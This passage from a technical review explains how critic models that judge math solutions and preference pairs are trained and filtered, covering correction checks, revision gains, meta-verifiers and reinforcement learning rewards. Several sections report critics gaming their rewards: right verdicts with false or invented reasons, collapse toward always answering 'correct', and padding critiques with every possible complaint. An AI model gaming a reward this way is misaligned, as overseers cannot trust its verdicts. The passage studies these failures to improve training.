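Filtering changes the mix of right and wrong solutions because critiques of right solutions pass more easily. SCRIT, from Tang and colleagues, started with about 332,000 right and 332,000 wrong solutions. Of these, 342,000 passed the filter, and 170,000 remained after balancing. If balancing kept all the critiques from the smaller group, about 77% of the critiques of right solutions passed the filter, compared with about 26% for wrong ones, and without balancing the critic would have seen about three right solutions for every wrong one. SCRIT's filter checks corrections instead of matching labels, but a label-match filter would favour right solutions for a similar reason.

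Avoiding a large surplus of correct solutions seems to matter more than the exact ratio of correct to wrong ones. When Tang and colleagues raised the share of wrong solutions from a quarter to a half, accuracy at correcting solutions rose from 55.1% to 56.8%, and at three quarters it was 56.6%. The F1 for locating errors still rose slightly at three quarters, but that may only reflect critics reporting errors more often, so there is little reason to go far beyond an even split.

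Balancing right and wrong solutions doesn't balance right and wrong steps. ThinkPRM's training set has 486 right and 514 wrong solutions, but 7,474 right steps and only 625 wrong ones. A critic that approved every step would agree with 92% of the step labels.

An even split also leaves other cues in place. If most first errors fall in steps 2 and 3, that will still be true after balancing, so a critic that has judged a solution wrong can still guess where the first error is. A developer could weaken this cue by choosing wrong solutions whose first errors are spread about evenly across early, middle and late steps. Balancing within each level of difficulty would similarly make the verdict harder to predict from how hard the problem looks. Both changes would mean discarding more data.

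### Whether noisy critiques do any harm

Filtering and balancing together can remove most of a dataset, but one influential result suggests this may be unnecessary. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o critique 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites, and trained models on the critiques without filtering them by verdict. About 20% of the 50 critiques they inspected were inaccurate, because they rejected correct work, missed errors or explained the problem imprecisely. Even so, the method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training the same model on GPT-4o's own answers to the questions raised it to only 50.4%.

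One inaccurate critique shows how bad the noise can be. The problem asks for the roots of (43/5)x² + 5x + 28/5, and the solution gives (−5 ± i√4191)/86. The critique calculates √213 instead of √4191. To make the two match, it multiplies √213 by √19.67, a number that does not come from the problem, and concludes that the answer "must be correct". The right answer is (−25 ± i√4191)/86. Wang and colleagues point out that the critique missed an error, but their correction is also wrong. Like the solution and the critique, it takes the term 4ac in the quadratic formula to be 238 instead of 192.64.

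The higher test scores show that the trained models got better at solving problems, but nobody scored their verdicts on other people's solutions. A critique can teach mathematics even when its verdict is wrong. For example, it may state the right formula but misjudge how the solution applied it. A model could learn mathematics from such text and still judge steps by their position or style. A critic is supposed to produce correct verdicts and reasons, so an error in either is a failure at its main task.

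Wang and colleagues tried having a trained model review its own answers, and this made the results worse. With the same sampling settings, the model solved 78.8% of the MATH problems when it answered directly, 77.2% when it critiqued and revised its answer in a single response, and 77.9% when it critiqued each answer separately and could try again up to eight times.

In one problem, a woman chooses one of four bowls and one of four glasses, and the task is to count the possible pairings. The model approved its own answer of 1. On another attempt, it reached the correct answer, 16, and agreed that the calculation was right, but still rejected the solution. Reviewing one's own work may be harder than reviewing someone else's, so this is only weak evidence about critics in general. But it shows that a model can become much better at mathematics by training on critiques and still be an unreliable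 judge.

The quality of the critiques also seems to matter for solving problems. The average score fell from 57.1% to 52.0% when the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the teacher, although a weaker teacher's critiques may differ in more than accuracy. To test the objection directly, one could use a single teacher's critiques, train one critic on all of them and another on an equally large filtered set, and compare how well they locate errors.

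## Filtering critiques by their content

A label-match filter keeps both critiques of step 3 of the shirt solution because both name the right step. To separate them, a filter has to check the reason as well as the verdict. The most common method is a correction check, in which a model revises the solution according to the critique and the filter keeps the critique only if the revision is correct. Some developers also ask a judge whether the critique is relevant, or have the teacher test its claims by running code.

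### SCRIT's correction check

In SCRIT, the teacher ends each critique c with a corrected solution t. Tang and colleagues keep the critique only if a second reading finds nothing wrong with t:

keep c if g(p, t) = (1, −1)

Here p is the problem and g is the same teacher model, now critiquing t without a reference solution. The 1 means g judges t correct, and the −1 means g finds no wrong step.

The check can catch critiques that place the error in the last step just because the answer is wrong, since the correction has to keep the steps before the named error. If a critique of the shirt solution places the error in step 4, the correction still contains a reduced price of 30 and a tax of 4. A careful reader would reject the correction whether it ends in 34, which is wrong, or in 33, which isn't the sum of 30 and 4.

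The check passed 51.4% of the problem-solution pairs. Leaving it out lowered F1 for locating errors by 3.0 points and correction accuracy by 0.8 points.

The check has two gaps. First, the teacher sees a correct reference solution when it writes t, so it can copy the correction. It could write "10% of 40 is not 4", copy the tax of 3 from the reference, and pass. Second, the validator is the same unaided critic that Tang and colleagues rejected as a teacher because it tended to approve wrong solutions. It didn't approve everything here, since almost half the pairs failed, but the pass rate doesn't show how many wrong corrections it accepted.

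A correction that reaches the right answer doesn't prove that the critique identified the faulty step, either. In one test problem, about cherry and cheese danishes, the critic blamed a different step from the human annotator and still reached the right answer. Tang and colleagues consider the annotator's label debatable in that case, but a critic that solves the problem again from the start could reach the right answer whichever step it blamed.

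### Counting successful revisions

Xi and colleagues give the critique to a separate model, the actor, which revises the solution ten times. If a(c) is the share of revisions with the right answer, the rule in AutoMathCritique is

keep c if a(c) > 0.3

so at least four of the ten must succeed. They call this soft filtering and contrast it with hard filtering, which accepts a critique if any revision succeeds. Their concern is that an actor may ignore a bad critique and repair the solution from its own knowledge.

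The soft rule reduces this risk when the actor is weak. Suppose a critique has no effect and the actor repairs the solution 20% of the time anyway. With ten revisions, the hard rule keeps the useless critique 89% of the time and the soft rule keeps it 12% of the time. But if the actor repairs the solution 70% of the time, the soft rule keeps the critique 99% of the time.

Xi and colleagues also say that soft filtering avoids losing good critiques when the actor makes occasional mistakes. This is true compared with filtering on a single revision, but not compared with the hard rule, which keeps everything the soft rule keeps and more. Crowdsourced annotators checked five random samples of 100 examples and judged 1.2% low quality, but a critique can read well and still have passed the filter because of the actor's own ability.

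Lan and colleagues compare critiques with each other instead of using a fixed threshold. In MultiCritique, pairs of critiques of the same response become training data for a reward model if GPT-4 graded one as clearly better. Because GPT-4's grades may be wrong, four 7-billion-parameter models then revise the response eight times each according to each critique. The filter keeps a pair only if

mean score of the 32 revisions from the better critique > mean score of the 32 revisions from the worse one

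For mathematics, a revision's score depends on whether its answer is right. For other tasks, a reward model scores it.

When Lan and colleagues skipped this filter, reinforcement learning made the critiques worse. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model's critiques at 5.71 out of 10. Reinforcement learning raised this rating to 6.07 with filtered pairs but lowered it to 4.84 with unfiltered pairs. Even with filtered pairs, revisions on mathematics and code didn't improve, with a pass rate of 19.33% before reinforcement learning and 19.26% after. Lan and colleagues attributed this to instability in evaluating such revisions.

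The comparison gives the same revisers two critiques of the same response, so the revisers' own ability affects both sides equally. However, it only tests whether one critique is better than the other, and both could be worse than no critique. It also requires no minimum margin. If two critiques of a mathematics solution are equally good and half of all revisions succeed, the supposedly better one comes out ahead about 45% of the time by chance.

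### The gain over revising without the critique

What a correction check should measure is how much the critique helps. Let s(c) be the success rate of revisions that follow critique c, and b the success rate when the same model revises the same solution without a critique. The gain is

gain(c) = s(c) − b

The following invented success rates show how much this can matter for the shirt solution.

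| What the reviser receives | Strong reviser | Weak reviser |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 70% | 10% |
| "The first error is in step 3." | 80% | 25% |
| "10% of 40 is not 4, so the tax is wrong." | 75% | 15% |
| "The tax applies to the reduced price of 30, so it should be 3." | 95% | 60% |

A threshold of 30% accepts both critiques with the strong reviser but only the sound one with the weak reviser. The gain separates the two critiques more clearly. With the strong reviser, it is 25 points for the sound critique and 5 for the unsound one.

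The unsound critique still has a positive gain because its verdict is right, and knowing where the error is helps the reviser even if the reason is false. The bare verdict in the second row is a stricter baseline. Compared with it, the unsound critique does 5 points worse with the strong reviser and 10 points worse with the weak one, because its reason misdirects the reviser. This comparison is better for detecting label imitation, since an imitating critic may get the verdict right and only the reason wrong.

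*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly, but on writing tasks rather than mathematics. The experiment varied only the feedback given to an 8-billion-parameter model as it revised its own drafts, which scored 72.33 on average.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
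| A trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| A 120-billion-parameter model's critique | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

A second attempt without any critique would have produced about a third of the trained critic's apparent gain and about two thirds of the much larger untrained critic's. The mismatched critiques are a good control because they have the same source and style as the matched ones. They did slightly worse than no critique, so the content of the trained critic's critiques did matter.

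In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues replaced smaller critics with larger ones and kept the reviser fixed. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the revisions hardly improved. Using a larger reviser with the same critiques improved the revisions substantially. Filtering critiques only by whether their revisions succeed can therefore favor critiques that were paired with a better reviser, even if the critiques themselves are no better.

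An early experiment by Saunders and colleagues had a similar result. Revisions based on critiques seemed to beat direct revisions only when the researchers selected the most helpful of several critiques. Even then, choosing the best of several direct revisions worked better with roughly equal computation.

The test problems also have to leave room for improvement. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) built three training sets that differed only in the critique text: critiques of the actual error, critiques taken from unrelated problems, or one fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect. The resulting models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on GSM8K, but the model already scored 85.3% before this training, so these results can't show whether the content of the critiques matters.

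One reason developers don't filter by gain is probably the compute it requires. With ten revisions of each kind and success rates near 75% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 2.5 points, so that a 5-point difference would be two standard errors, takes more than 500 revisions of each kind. Developers can measure the average gain of a whole dataset with much less compute, and they could filter single critiques by keeping only those with large gains.

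A large gain doesn't prove that the teacher checked the solution. If the teacher was given the right answer and writes "the total should be 33", nearly every revision will succeed. Such a critique may have the highest gain, but training on it teaches the critic to state the right answer, which it won't be given when it critiques new solutions.

### Asking whether the critique is relevant

Jin and colleagues, who train a strong model with critiques from a weaker one, combine a correction check with a judgment of the critique itself. For a question x, an answer y, a critique f and a revised answer ŷ, they compute

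h = r_out(x, ŷ) × r_rub(x, y, f)

The first factor is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful for guiding revision, and 0 otherwise. The filter keeps only critiques with h = 1.

Jin and colleagues added the second factor because a correct revision may follow a vague or irrelevant critique that had nothing to do with the improvement. The factor is also needed because the formula doesn't require the original answer to be wrong. If the strong model's original answer was correct and it ignores the critique, the revision will be correct too. Their science questions also come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test, so a reviser that is told only that its answer is wrong and picks one of the other three options at random will be right a third of the time.

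They report no ablation of either factor, so their results don't show how much each contributes, but they compared critiques of different quality on GPQA. With sixteen attempts per question, the strong model found the right answer at least once for 83.8% of questions without critiques and for 90.4% with them. Reusing a random critique of another answer to the same question gave 87.4%, and reusing a misleading one, where one existed, gave 83.3%. Bad critiques worked less well here than on the instruction-following test, where even they raised the score. The baseline consists of first answers rather than revisions made without a critique, so part of the 6.6-point gain may come from the second attempt.

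Kim and colleagues come closest to the missing ablation. They trained one critic with a reward for better revisions, another with a reward for critiques that a judge rated highly, and a third with a joint reward. For the joint reward, the judge saw the task, draft, critique and revision together, and assessed whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. Critiques from the three critics raised the score by 2.11, 1.90 and 2.78 points, respectively. The study used rewards instead of filters, and its tasks were writing tasks, but the results suggest that neither the outcome nor the judge's rating of the critique is enough by itself.

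For the joint score, the judge sees both the critique and the revision, so it can check whether they are connected. In h, the judge of relevance doesn't consider the revision, so a relevant critique and a correct revision can both pass even if they are unrelated. The joint judge can still be wrong about the connection. When Kim and colleagues had a second model, from a different company, score the same 800 revisions, it agreed with the first on 77.9% of the untied comparisons.

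### Running code

A program can test some of a critique's claims without anyone revising the solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, use this when they write training critiques for a generative PRM. For each step, the teacher, QwQ-32B, goes through the following procedure:

1. It analyses the step in words.
2. It writes a short Python program to check the step.
3. The system runs the program and adds the output to the critique.
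4. The teacher reads the output and continues. If it conflicts with the analysis, the teacher usually reconsiders until the two agree.

After the last step, the teacher gave the number of the first wrong step. Zhao and colleagues then applied consensus filtering with Monte Carlo labels, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

Their Monte Carlo labels use a relative rule, which counts a step as correct if the ratio of the success rate of continuations after it to the success rate before it is at least 0.8. If 90% of continuations succeed before step 3 of the shirt solution and 20% succeed after it, the ratio is 0.22 and the step counts as wrong. The usual hard rule would probably have accepted it. The relative rule raised ProcessBench F1 from 73.2 to 75.2.

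Code contributed less than the written analysis. The table gives F1 scores for 7-billion-parameter models. All scores except those in the first row come from combining eight critiques of each solution.

| Training data | Used when judging | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Verdict only | 60.0 |
| Code | Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code | Code, run | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | 79.3 |
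| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, not run | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, run | 80.5 |

Running the code adds 5.4 points when the model writes no analysis, but only 0.6 when it does. The best evidence on training comes from two models that both use only the analysis when judging. The one trained on critiques with code scored 79.3 and the one trained without code scored 78.8, a difference that could easily be noise. In the extended version, *GenPRM* (2025), the results are uneven across tests. Analysis with code beat analysis alone by 4.6 points on GSM8K but did 2.1 points worse on OlympiadBench.

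Running code can expose false arithmetic in a critique, but it can't show that the teacher chose the right calculation. In the shirt solution, a program that multiplies 40 by 0.10 prints 4, which disproves "10% of 40 is not 4". The same output also seems to support the critique that approves step 3 because "10% of 40 is 4". To find the real error, the teacher has to write a program that multiplies 30 by 0.10, and it will do so only if it has already identified what the tax applies to.

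*GenPRM* also tests whether critiques help models revise their solutions. Across four mathematics tests and two models that wrote the solutions, average accuracy was 45.7% before revision, 46.3% after the models revised using their own critiques, and 49.8% after they revised using critiques from the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM. The gain over self-critique was 3.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the better critic rather than the second attempt.

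### Validators that share the teacher's blind spots

SCRIT uses the same model to write the correction and to approve it. If that model has wrongly learned that tax always applies to the full price, it may make this mistake in the correction and fail to detect it in the review.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how common this problem is by having 37 open models solve problems from nine datasets and judge solutions. Among post-trained models, better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions more closely resembled their own.

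Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by the verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Gains were smallest when models judged their own work and largest when they judged the work of models from other families. Suppose 80% of a teacher's corrections are right and a validator accepts 95% of those. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 93% of the accepted corrections are right, 13 points more than without filtering. If the validator tends to miss the same errors as the teacher and accepts 70% of the wrong ones, 84% are right, a gain of 4 points.

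SCRIT's check may still have some value, because the Qwen2.5 family, which includes SCRIT's model, did gain something from judging its own work. The later Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A developer who repeated SCRIT's method with a reasoning model might therefore get less from the check. The study also concerns whole solutions. A model may miss its own mistakes because they fall on problems it finds hard to judge, rather than because it favours its own work, but the effect on a filter is the same either way.

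Using a validator from another model family should help, as should comparing the correction's final answer with a known answer. If the known answer is reliable, this comparison doesn't depend on any model's judgment. MultiCritique uses four models for its revisions, but for tasks other than mathematics the scores come from a single reward model in the InternLM2 family, which also includes one of its four teachers and the model it trains.

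### The shift towards easy problems

Critiques pass correction checks more often when the reviser or validator can solve the problem. In SCRIT, 91.8% of pairs from GSM8K passed, compared with 77.6% from Orca-Math, another set of word problems, and 27.1% from olympiads. The pass rate fell as the seven models that wrote the solutions disagreed more, from 91.7% when they all gave the same answer to 15.5% when each gave a different one. It varied much less by which model wrote the solution, from 48.9% to 57.4%.

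If a dataset began with equal numbers of GSM8K and olympiad pairs, filtering at these pass rates would leave it with 77% GSM8K pairs. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions afterwards wouldn't restore the mix. A fixed threshold such as AutoMathCritique's also favors easier problems. It rejects a sound critique that raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0% to 20%, and it usually accepts a useless critique of a solution that the actor would fix half the time anyway.

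This shift may not harm the critic. When Tang and colleagues chose 10,000 training examples from problems with few different answers, F1 for locating errors rose from 40.2 to 42.3. Choosing problems with many different answers lowered it to 38.1. They suggest that the teacher writes better critiques of simpler problems. But accuracy at correcting solutions fell slightly with either choice, from 56.8% to 56.2% with few answers and 55.8% with many. The full SCRIT model also improved on the harder parts of ProcessBench, by 7.0 points on OlympiadBench and 7.8 on Omni-MATH, although its scores there remained low, at 32.5 and 27.8.

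Developers could reduce the shift by keeping more hard examples, either by setting a quota for each level of difficulty or by sampling more critiques of hard problems. However, sampling more critiques would also give bad ones more chances to pass the filter.

### Which critiques of the shirt solution survive

The table shows what each filter would probably do with five critiques of the shirt solution. The second filter uses the strong reviser and the 30% threshold, and the third uses enough revisions to measure the gain accurately.

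| Critique | Label match | Revision succeeds | Gain over bare verdict | Running the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tax applies to the reduced price of 30, so it should be 3." | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "10% of 40 is not 4, so step 3 is wrong." | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| "Step 3 is wrong. The tax should be 3." | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "Step 4 is wrong. The total should be 33." | Removed | Kept | Kept | Removed |
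| "10% of 40 is 4, so step 3 is correct." | Removed | May be kept | Removed | Kept |

None of these four filters removes the third critique, which gives the right number without a reason. A judge of relevance might remove it if the judge's instructions require an explanation. Some developers train a separate model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether a critique's claims are correct, mainly for use in reinforcement learning.

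Critiques of correct solutions are harder to filter. Suppose the shop charges its 10% tax on the full $40, which makes the solution correct. The critique "10% of 40 is 4, so step 3 is correct" then has the right verdict and correct arithmetic. It also passes every correction check, because a reviser that follows it will leave the answer at 34, which is now correct. But a teacher that never checked what the tax applies to would write the same sentence about the original problem, where step 3 is wrong.

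## Training critics by reinforcement learning

A filter can only choose among critiques that a teacher has already written. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques and earns a reward when their verdicts match the error labels. It no longer has a teacher to copy, but it can still imitate the labels because its reward doesn't depend on how it reached the verdict.

### The reward and the update

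Most developers combine a reward of 1 or 0, like the one in *DeepCritic*, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares critiques of the same solution with each other:

1. The critic writes several critiques of one solution, often eight.
2. A program gives each critique i a reward R_i.
3. Each critique gets an advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
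4. Training raises the probability of every token in critiques with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, within limits that keep each update small.

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the shirt solution and two of them name step 3. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two critiques get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If one of the two says "the tax applies to the reduced price" and the other says "10% of 40 is not 4", training reinforces both equally, even though the second claim is false. If the eight verdicts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the critic learns nothing from that solution.

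Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in two ways that matter for label imitation. First, the verdict may account for less than 1% of the loss in fine-tuning, but it determines the entire reward in reinforcement learning. Training therefore pushes the critic much harder toward correct verdicts, whether it reaches them by checking or by any other means. Second, the critic practices on its own earlier verdicts, including the wrong ones that filtered training critiques leave out, so it may learn how much to rely on them.

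### Gains over fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues applied this reward to the critic they had fine-tuned on 4,500 long critiques. They trained one version on 40,700 solutions with human labels from PRM800K and another on 14,200 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. The table shows F1 scores. MR-GSM8K is another test built from grade-school problems, and the last four tests make up ProcessBench.

| Test | After fine-tuning | Then Monte Carlo labels | Then human labels |
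|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | 67.1 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| PRM800K | 48.0 | 55.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 61.2 | 65.9 | 72.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.0 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 43.0 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 54.1 | 63.5 | 67.1 |

The Monte Carlo labels did well partly because the team filtered them strictly. It kept a wrong solution only if every continuation failed from the labeled step onward and more than half succeeded from each step before it. This removes many of the doubtful labels, but it also favors problems that the completer can usually solve.

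Human labels gave better results than automatic ones, by 3.6 points on average, but there were almost three times as many of them. The largest gap, 7 points, is on MATH, which also supplied the problems in PRM800K, so familiarity probably explains some of it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, averaged 63.4 with no training as a critic, which is about the level an ordinary model reached after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatic labels.

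*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training more directly. It reports that when a critic is fine-tuned on a fixed set of selected critiques, as ThinkPRM and GenPRM are, it improves quickly at first and then stagnates. The StepWiser critic, trained by reinforcement learning, clearly outperformed fine-tuned baselines at judging steps. It judges one section of a solution at a time, seeing the problem and the earlier sections but not its own earlier verdicts, so a wrong verdict on one section can't influence the next.

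Label imbalance is a greater risk in reinforcement learning. For one of the models Xiong and colleagues used, 70.2% of the Monte Carlo labels were "correct", so a critic that always answered "correct" would earn an average reward of 0.70. In early experiments, the critic's behavior degenerated toward this strategy. They therefore discarded "correct" examples until the two labels were equally common, which lowered that strategy's average reward to 0.50. They consider this balancing essential for stable training.

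Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts can also reduce leniency it picked up in fine-tuning. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems and critique each of its steps as it went. They first fine-tuned it on about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers and, in the full version, a second reward for correctly judging its own final answer. No reward depended on its verdicts on the earlier steps.

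| Training | Steps flagged as wrong | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.0% | 31.1% | 94.3% | 45.9 |
| Then reward for answers | 11.1% | 31.6% | 93.9% | 46.4 |
| Then rewards for answers and verdicts | 23.1% | 57.3% | 85.1% | 67.4 |

GPT-5-mini, which supplied the step labels for this test, marked about 20% of the steps as wrong. The fine-tuned model flagged roughly half as many. The middle row is a control, and it shows that reinforcement learning on answers alone did not change this leniency.

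Much of the improvement, however, comes from the critic objecting more readily. The published counts imply that 59% of the steps the fine-tuned model flagged were wrong, compared with 49% for the final model. The standard measure d′ (d-prime) shows how well a judge separates two classes, regardless of how readily it objects. Calculated from the averages in the table, it rises only from about 1.1 to 1.2.

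Xu and colleagues found no sign that the critic was gaming its reward, and they report that it flagged steps as wrong at close to the true error rate. That rules out a critic that accepts everything, but a critic that flagged 20% of steps at random would also match it. The true rate is also uncertain. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5-mini called 19.2% of steps wrong and Claude Opus 4.7 only 10.1%. The final critic also still missed plain errors, such as one solution's claim that 3 megaparsecs are 3,000 parsecs, when they are 3 million.

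### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

None of these scores measures whether the critic's reasons were sound. Wang and colleagues measured this for models that compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better one. When the model picked correctly, its critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for an open 7-billion-parameter judge.

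In one of their examples, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Under an outcome-only reward, the judge would receive the full reward for a critique that denies the main problem.

A critique is "flawed" here if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that its main arguments didn't sufficiently match a human annotator's. The category therefore includes true but minor complaints as well as false ones, and perhaps some good reasons the annotator didn't think of.

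When the same study had models solve problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, almost no correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible outcomes, since a judge with two options can guess correctly half the time but a guessed numerical answer is almost never right.

The earlier filtering example, in which 40% of critiques were guesses, also applies to reinforcement learning. Guesses made up 27% of the right verdicts when there were two possible verdicts and 8% when there were nine, or 23% if position cues helped. They would make up less than 0.1% if the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. By this measure, locating the first error falls between judging preferences and solving math problems. The share of guesses depends on how many verdicts remain plausible after a glance at the solution, which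 is usually fewer than the number of steps suggests.

Some direct evidence supports this middle position. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had two annotators with doctoral-level training read a trained critic's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The critic located the first error in 47 cases, but its explanation was inaccurate in 9 of those (19%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%, and the annotators used a different standard from Gemini's. Still, the share looks closer to the one for preference judging than to the one for solving mathematics.

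The near-absence of a gap in mathematics may not generalize either. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step. Those solutions were written by older models for problems harder than those in MATH-500, and the doctoral-level annotators may have been stricter than a model comparing solutions with a reference.

### Grading the critique with a meta-verifier

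Because an outcome-only reward leaves the reasons unsupervised, some developers add a second reward for the critique itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Their verifier reads a proof, lists any problems it finds, and gives a score s′ of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts supplied the true score s, and the basic reward is

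R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

With only three possible scores, there is plenty of room for luck. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier can earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. They therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the problems named in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, also runs from 0 to 1, and the full reward is

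R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the parts means that a good score can't make up for a bad reason. If the shirt solution were graded this way, "10% of 40 is not 4" would earn nothing from a competent meta-verifier, even with the right score.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. This shows that a critic's reasons can improve without any change in score accuracy, the figure that most tests report. But the meta-verifier graded the analyses, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the rise could reflect analyses that earn high grades without being true. New grades from experts would be a better test.

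A meta-verifier is itself trained on labels. If experts tended to give high grades to long analyses that quote the proof, for example, the meta-verifier could learn to reward length and quotation without checking the claims. The verifier would then learn to write long analyses with many quotations. Adding a meta-verifier shifts the risk of label imitation to the meta-verifier, and it helps only if judging a stated objection is easier than finding one.

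Shao and colleagues believe that checking a critique is easier than finding the error, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This seems right when a critique makes a definite claim. Testing "10% of 40 is not 4" takes one multiplication, while finding the real error in the shirt solution requires understanding what the tax applies to. The advantage largely disappears when the verifier overlooks an error and reports no problems, because the meta-verifier then has no claim to test and has to search the proof itself.

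The team later used this asymmetry to produce labels. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a problem. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely, and the team found that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgment. By then, one model was both verifier and meta-verifier, so a proof with an error that the model tends to miss in both roles would be labeled correct.

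### Comparing critiques with human ones

Wang and colleagues doubted that a model could judge a critique without something to compare it with. They tested this on 49 critiques they had marked as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92% of the time when it compared their core arguments with those of a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small and, unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, these judges had no special training, but the difference is large for both models.

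They therefore used the comparison as a reward. A critique with the wrong verdict gets 0, and one with the right verdict gets 1, plus a bonus if its core arguments overlap enough with the human ones. Giving the bonus for wrong verdicts as well made the judge less accurate. Measuring only how many of the human's points the critique mentioned also reduced accuracy and led to reward hacking, presumably because a critique can cover more points by listing every possible complaint.

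Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for examples that had only preference labels. They had to keep updating it during training because its accuracy fell as the judge's critiques changed. Without MetaRM, giving the bonus only on the examples with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the seven test scores average 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives 64.8% for the first figure, which doesn't match its own seven scores.) The critiques changed more noticeably than the accuracy. Across a validation set, the judge trained on verdicts alone used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the judge trained with the bonus used 4,436. The first relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", and the second more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated".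 A judge that writes its critique to accompany a verdict would be expected to reuse a few phrases that fit almost any response.

A single similarity score says little about what a critique got wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, instead turn human critiques into lists of key points. One model learns from 12,000 human critiques to write the points that a good critique of a given pair of responses should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the quality score is

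q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

so a false statement costs twice as much as an omission. A critique that covers two of four points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. As in the earlier method, the score adds to the reward only if the verdict is right.

The lists also help when every critique in a group has the wrong verdict, which would normally teach the judge nothing. The judge then revises one critique after seeing the key points and how they were marked, but not the preference label. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original. This brings back a form of hinted critique, since the judge won't have the key points when it is deployed. A revision that reaches the right verdict by luck would also be accepted.

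Including the quality score in the training of a 12-billion-parameter judge reduced the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 68.2% to 70.3%. The method also extended to 48,000 examples without human critiques. Applying the quality score and the guided revisions only to the examples with human critiques resulted in a 22.1% share of unreliable critiques.

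A critique counts as reliable in these figures if it agrees with the human one, which is close to what the judge is rewarded for. A judge could therefore improve its figures partly by learning what annotators usually mention. On another measure of agreement with human critiques, the judge scored only 19.4 out of 100, up from 15.0 without the quality score. A revision test of a smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge provides better evidence. Two other models improved answers to mathematics, code and general questions more with its critiques than with those of judges trained by competing methods.

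Both methods come from preference judging, where two careful people can give different good reasons for a preference. A step-level critic in mathematics has an easier target, because the first error usually has one correct explanation. Annotators would still have to write that explanation, because PRM800K records only which steps are wrong.

### Rewarding the revisions that follow

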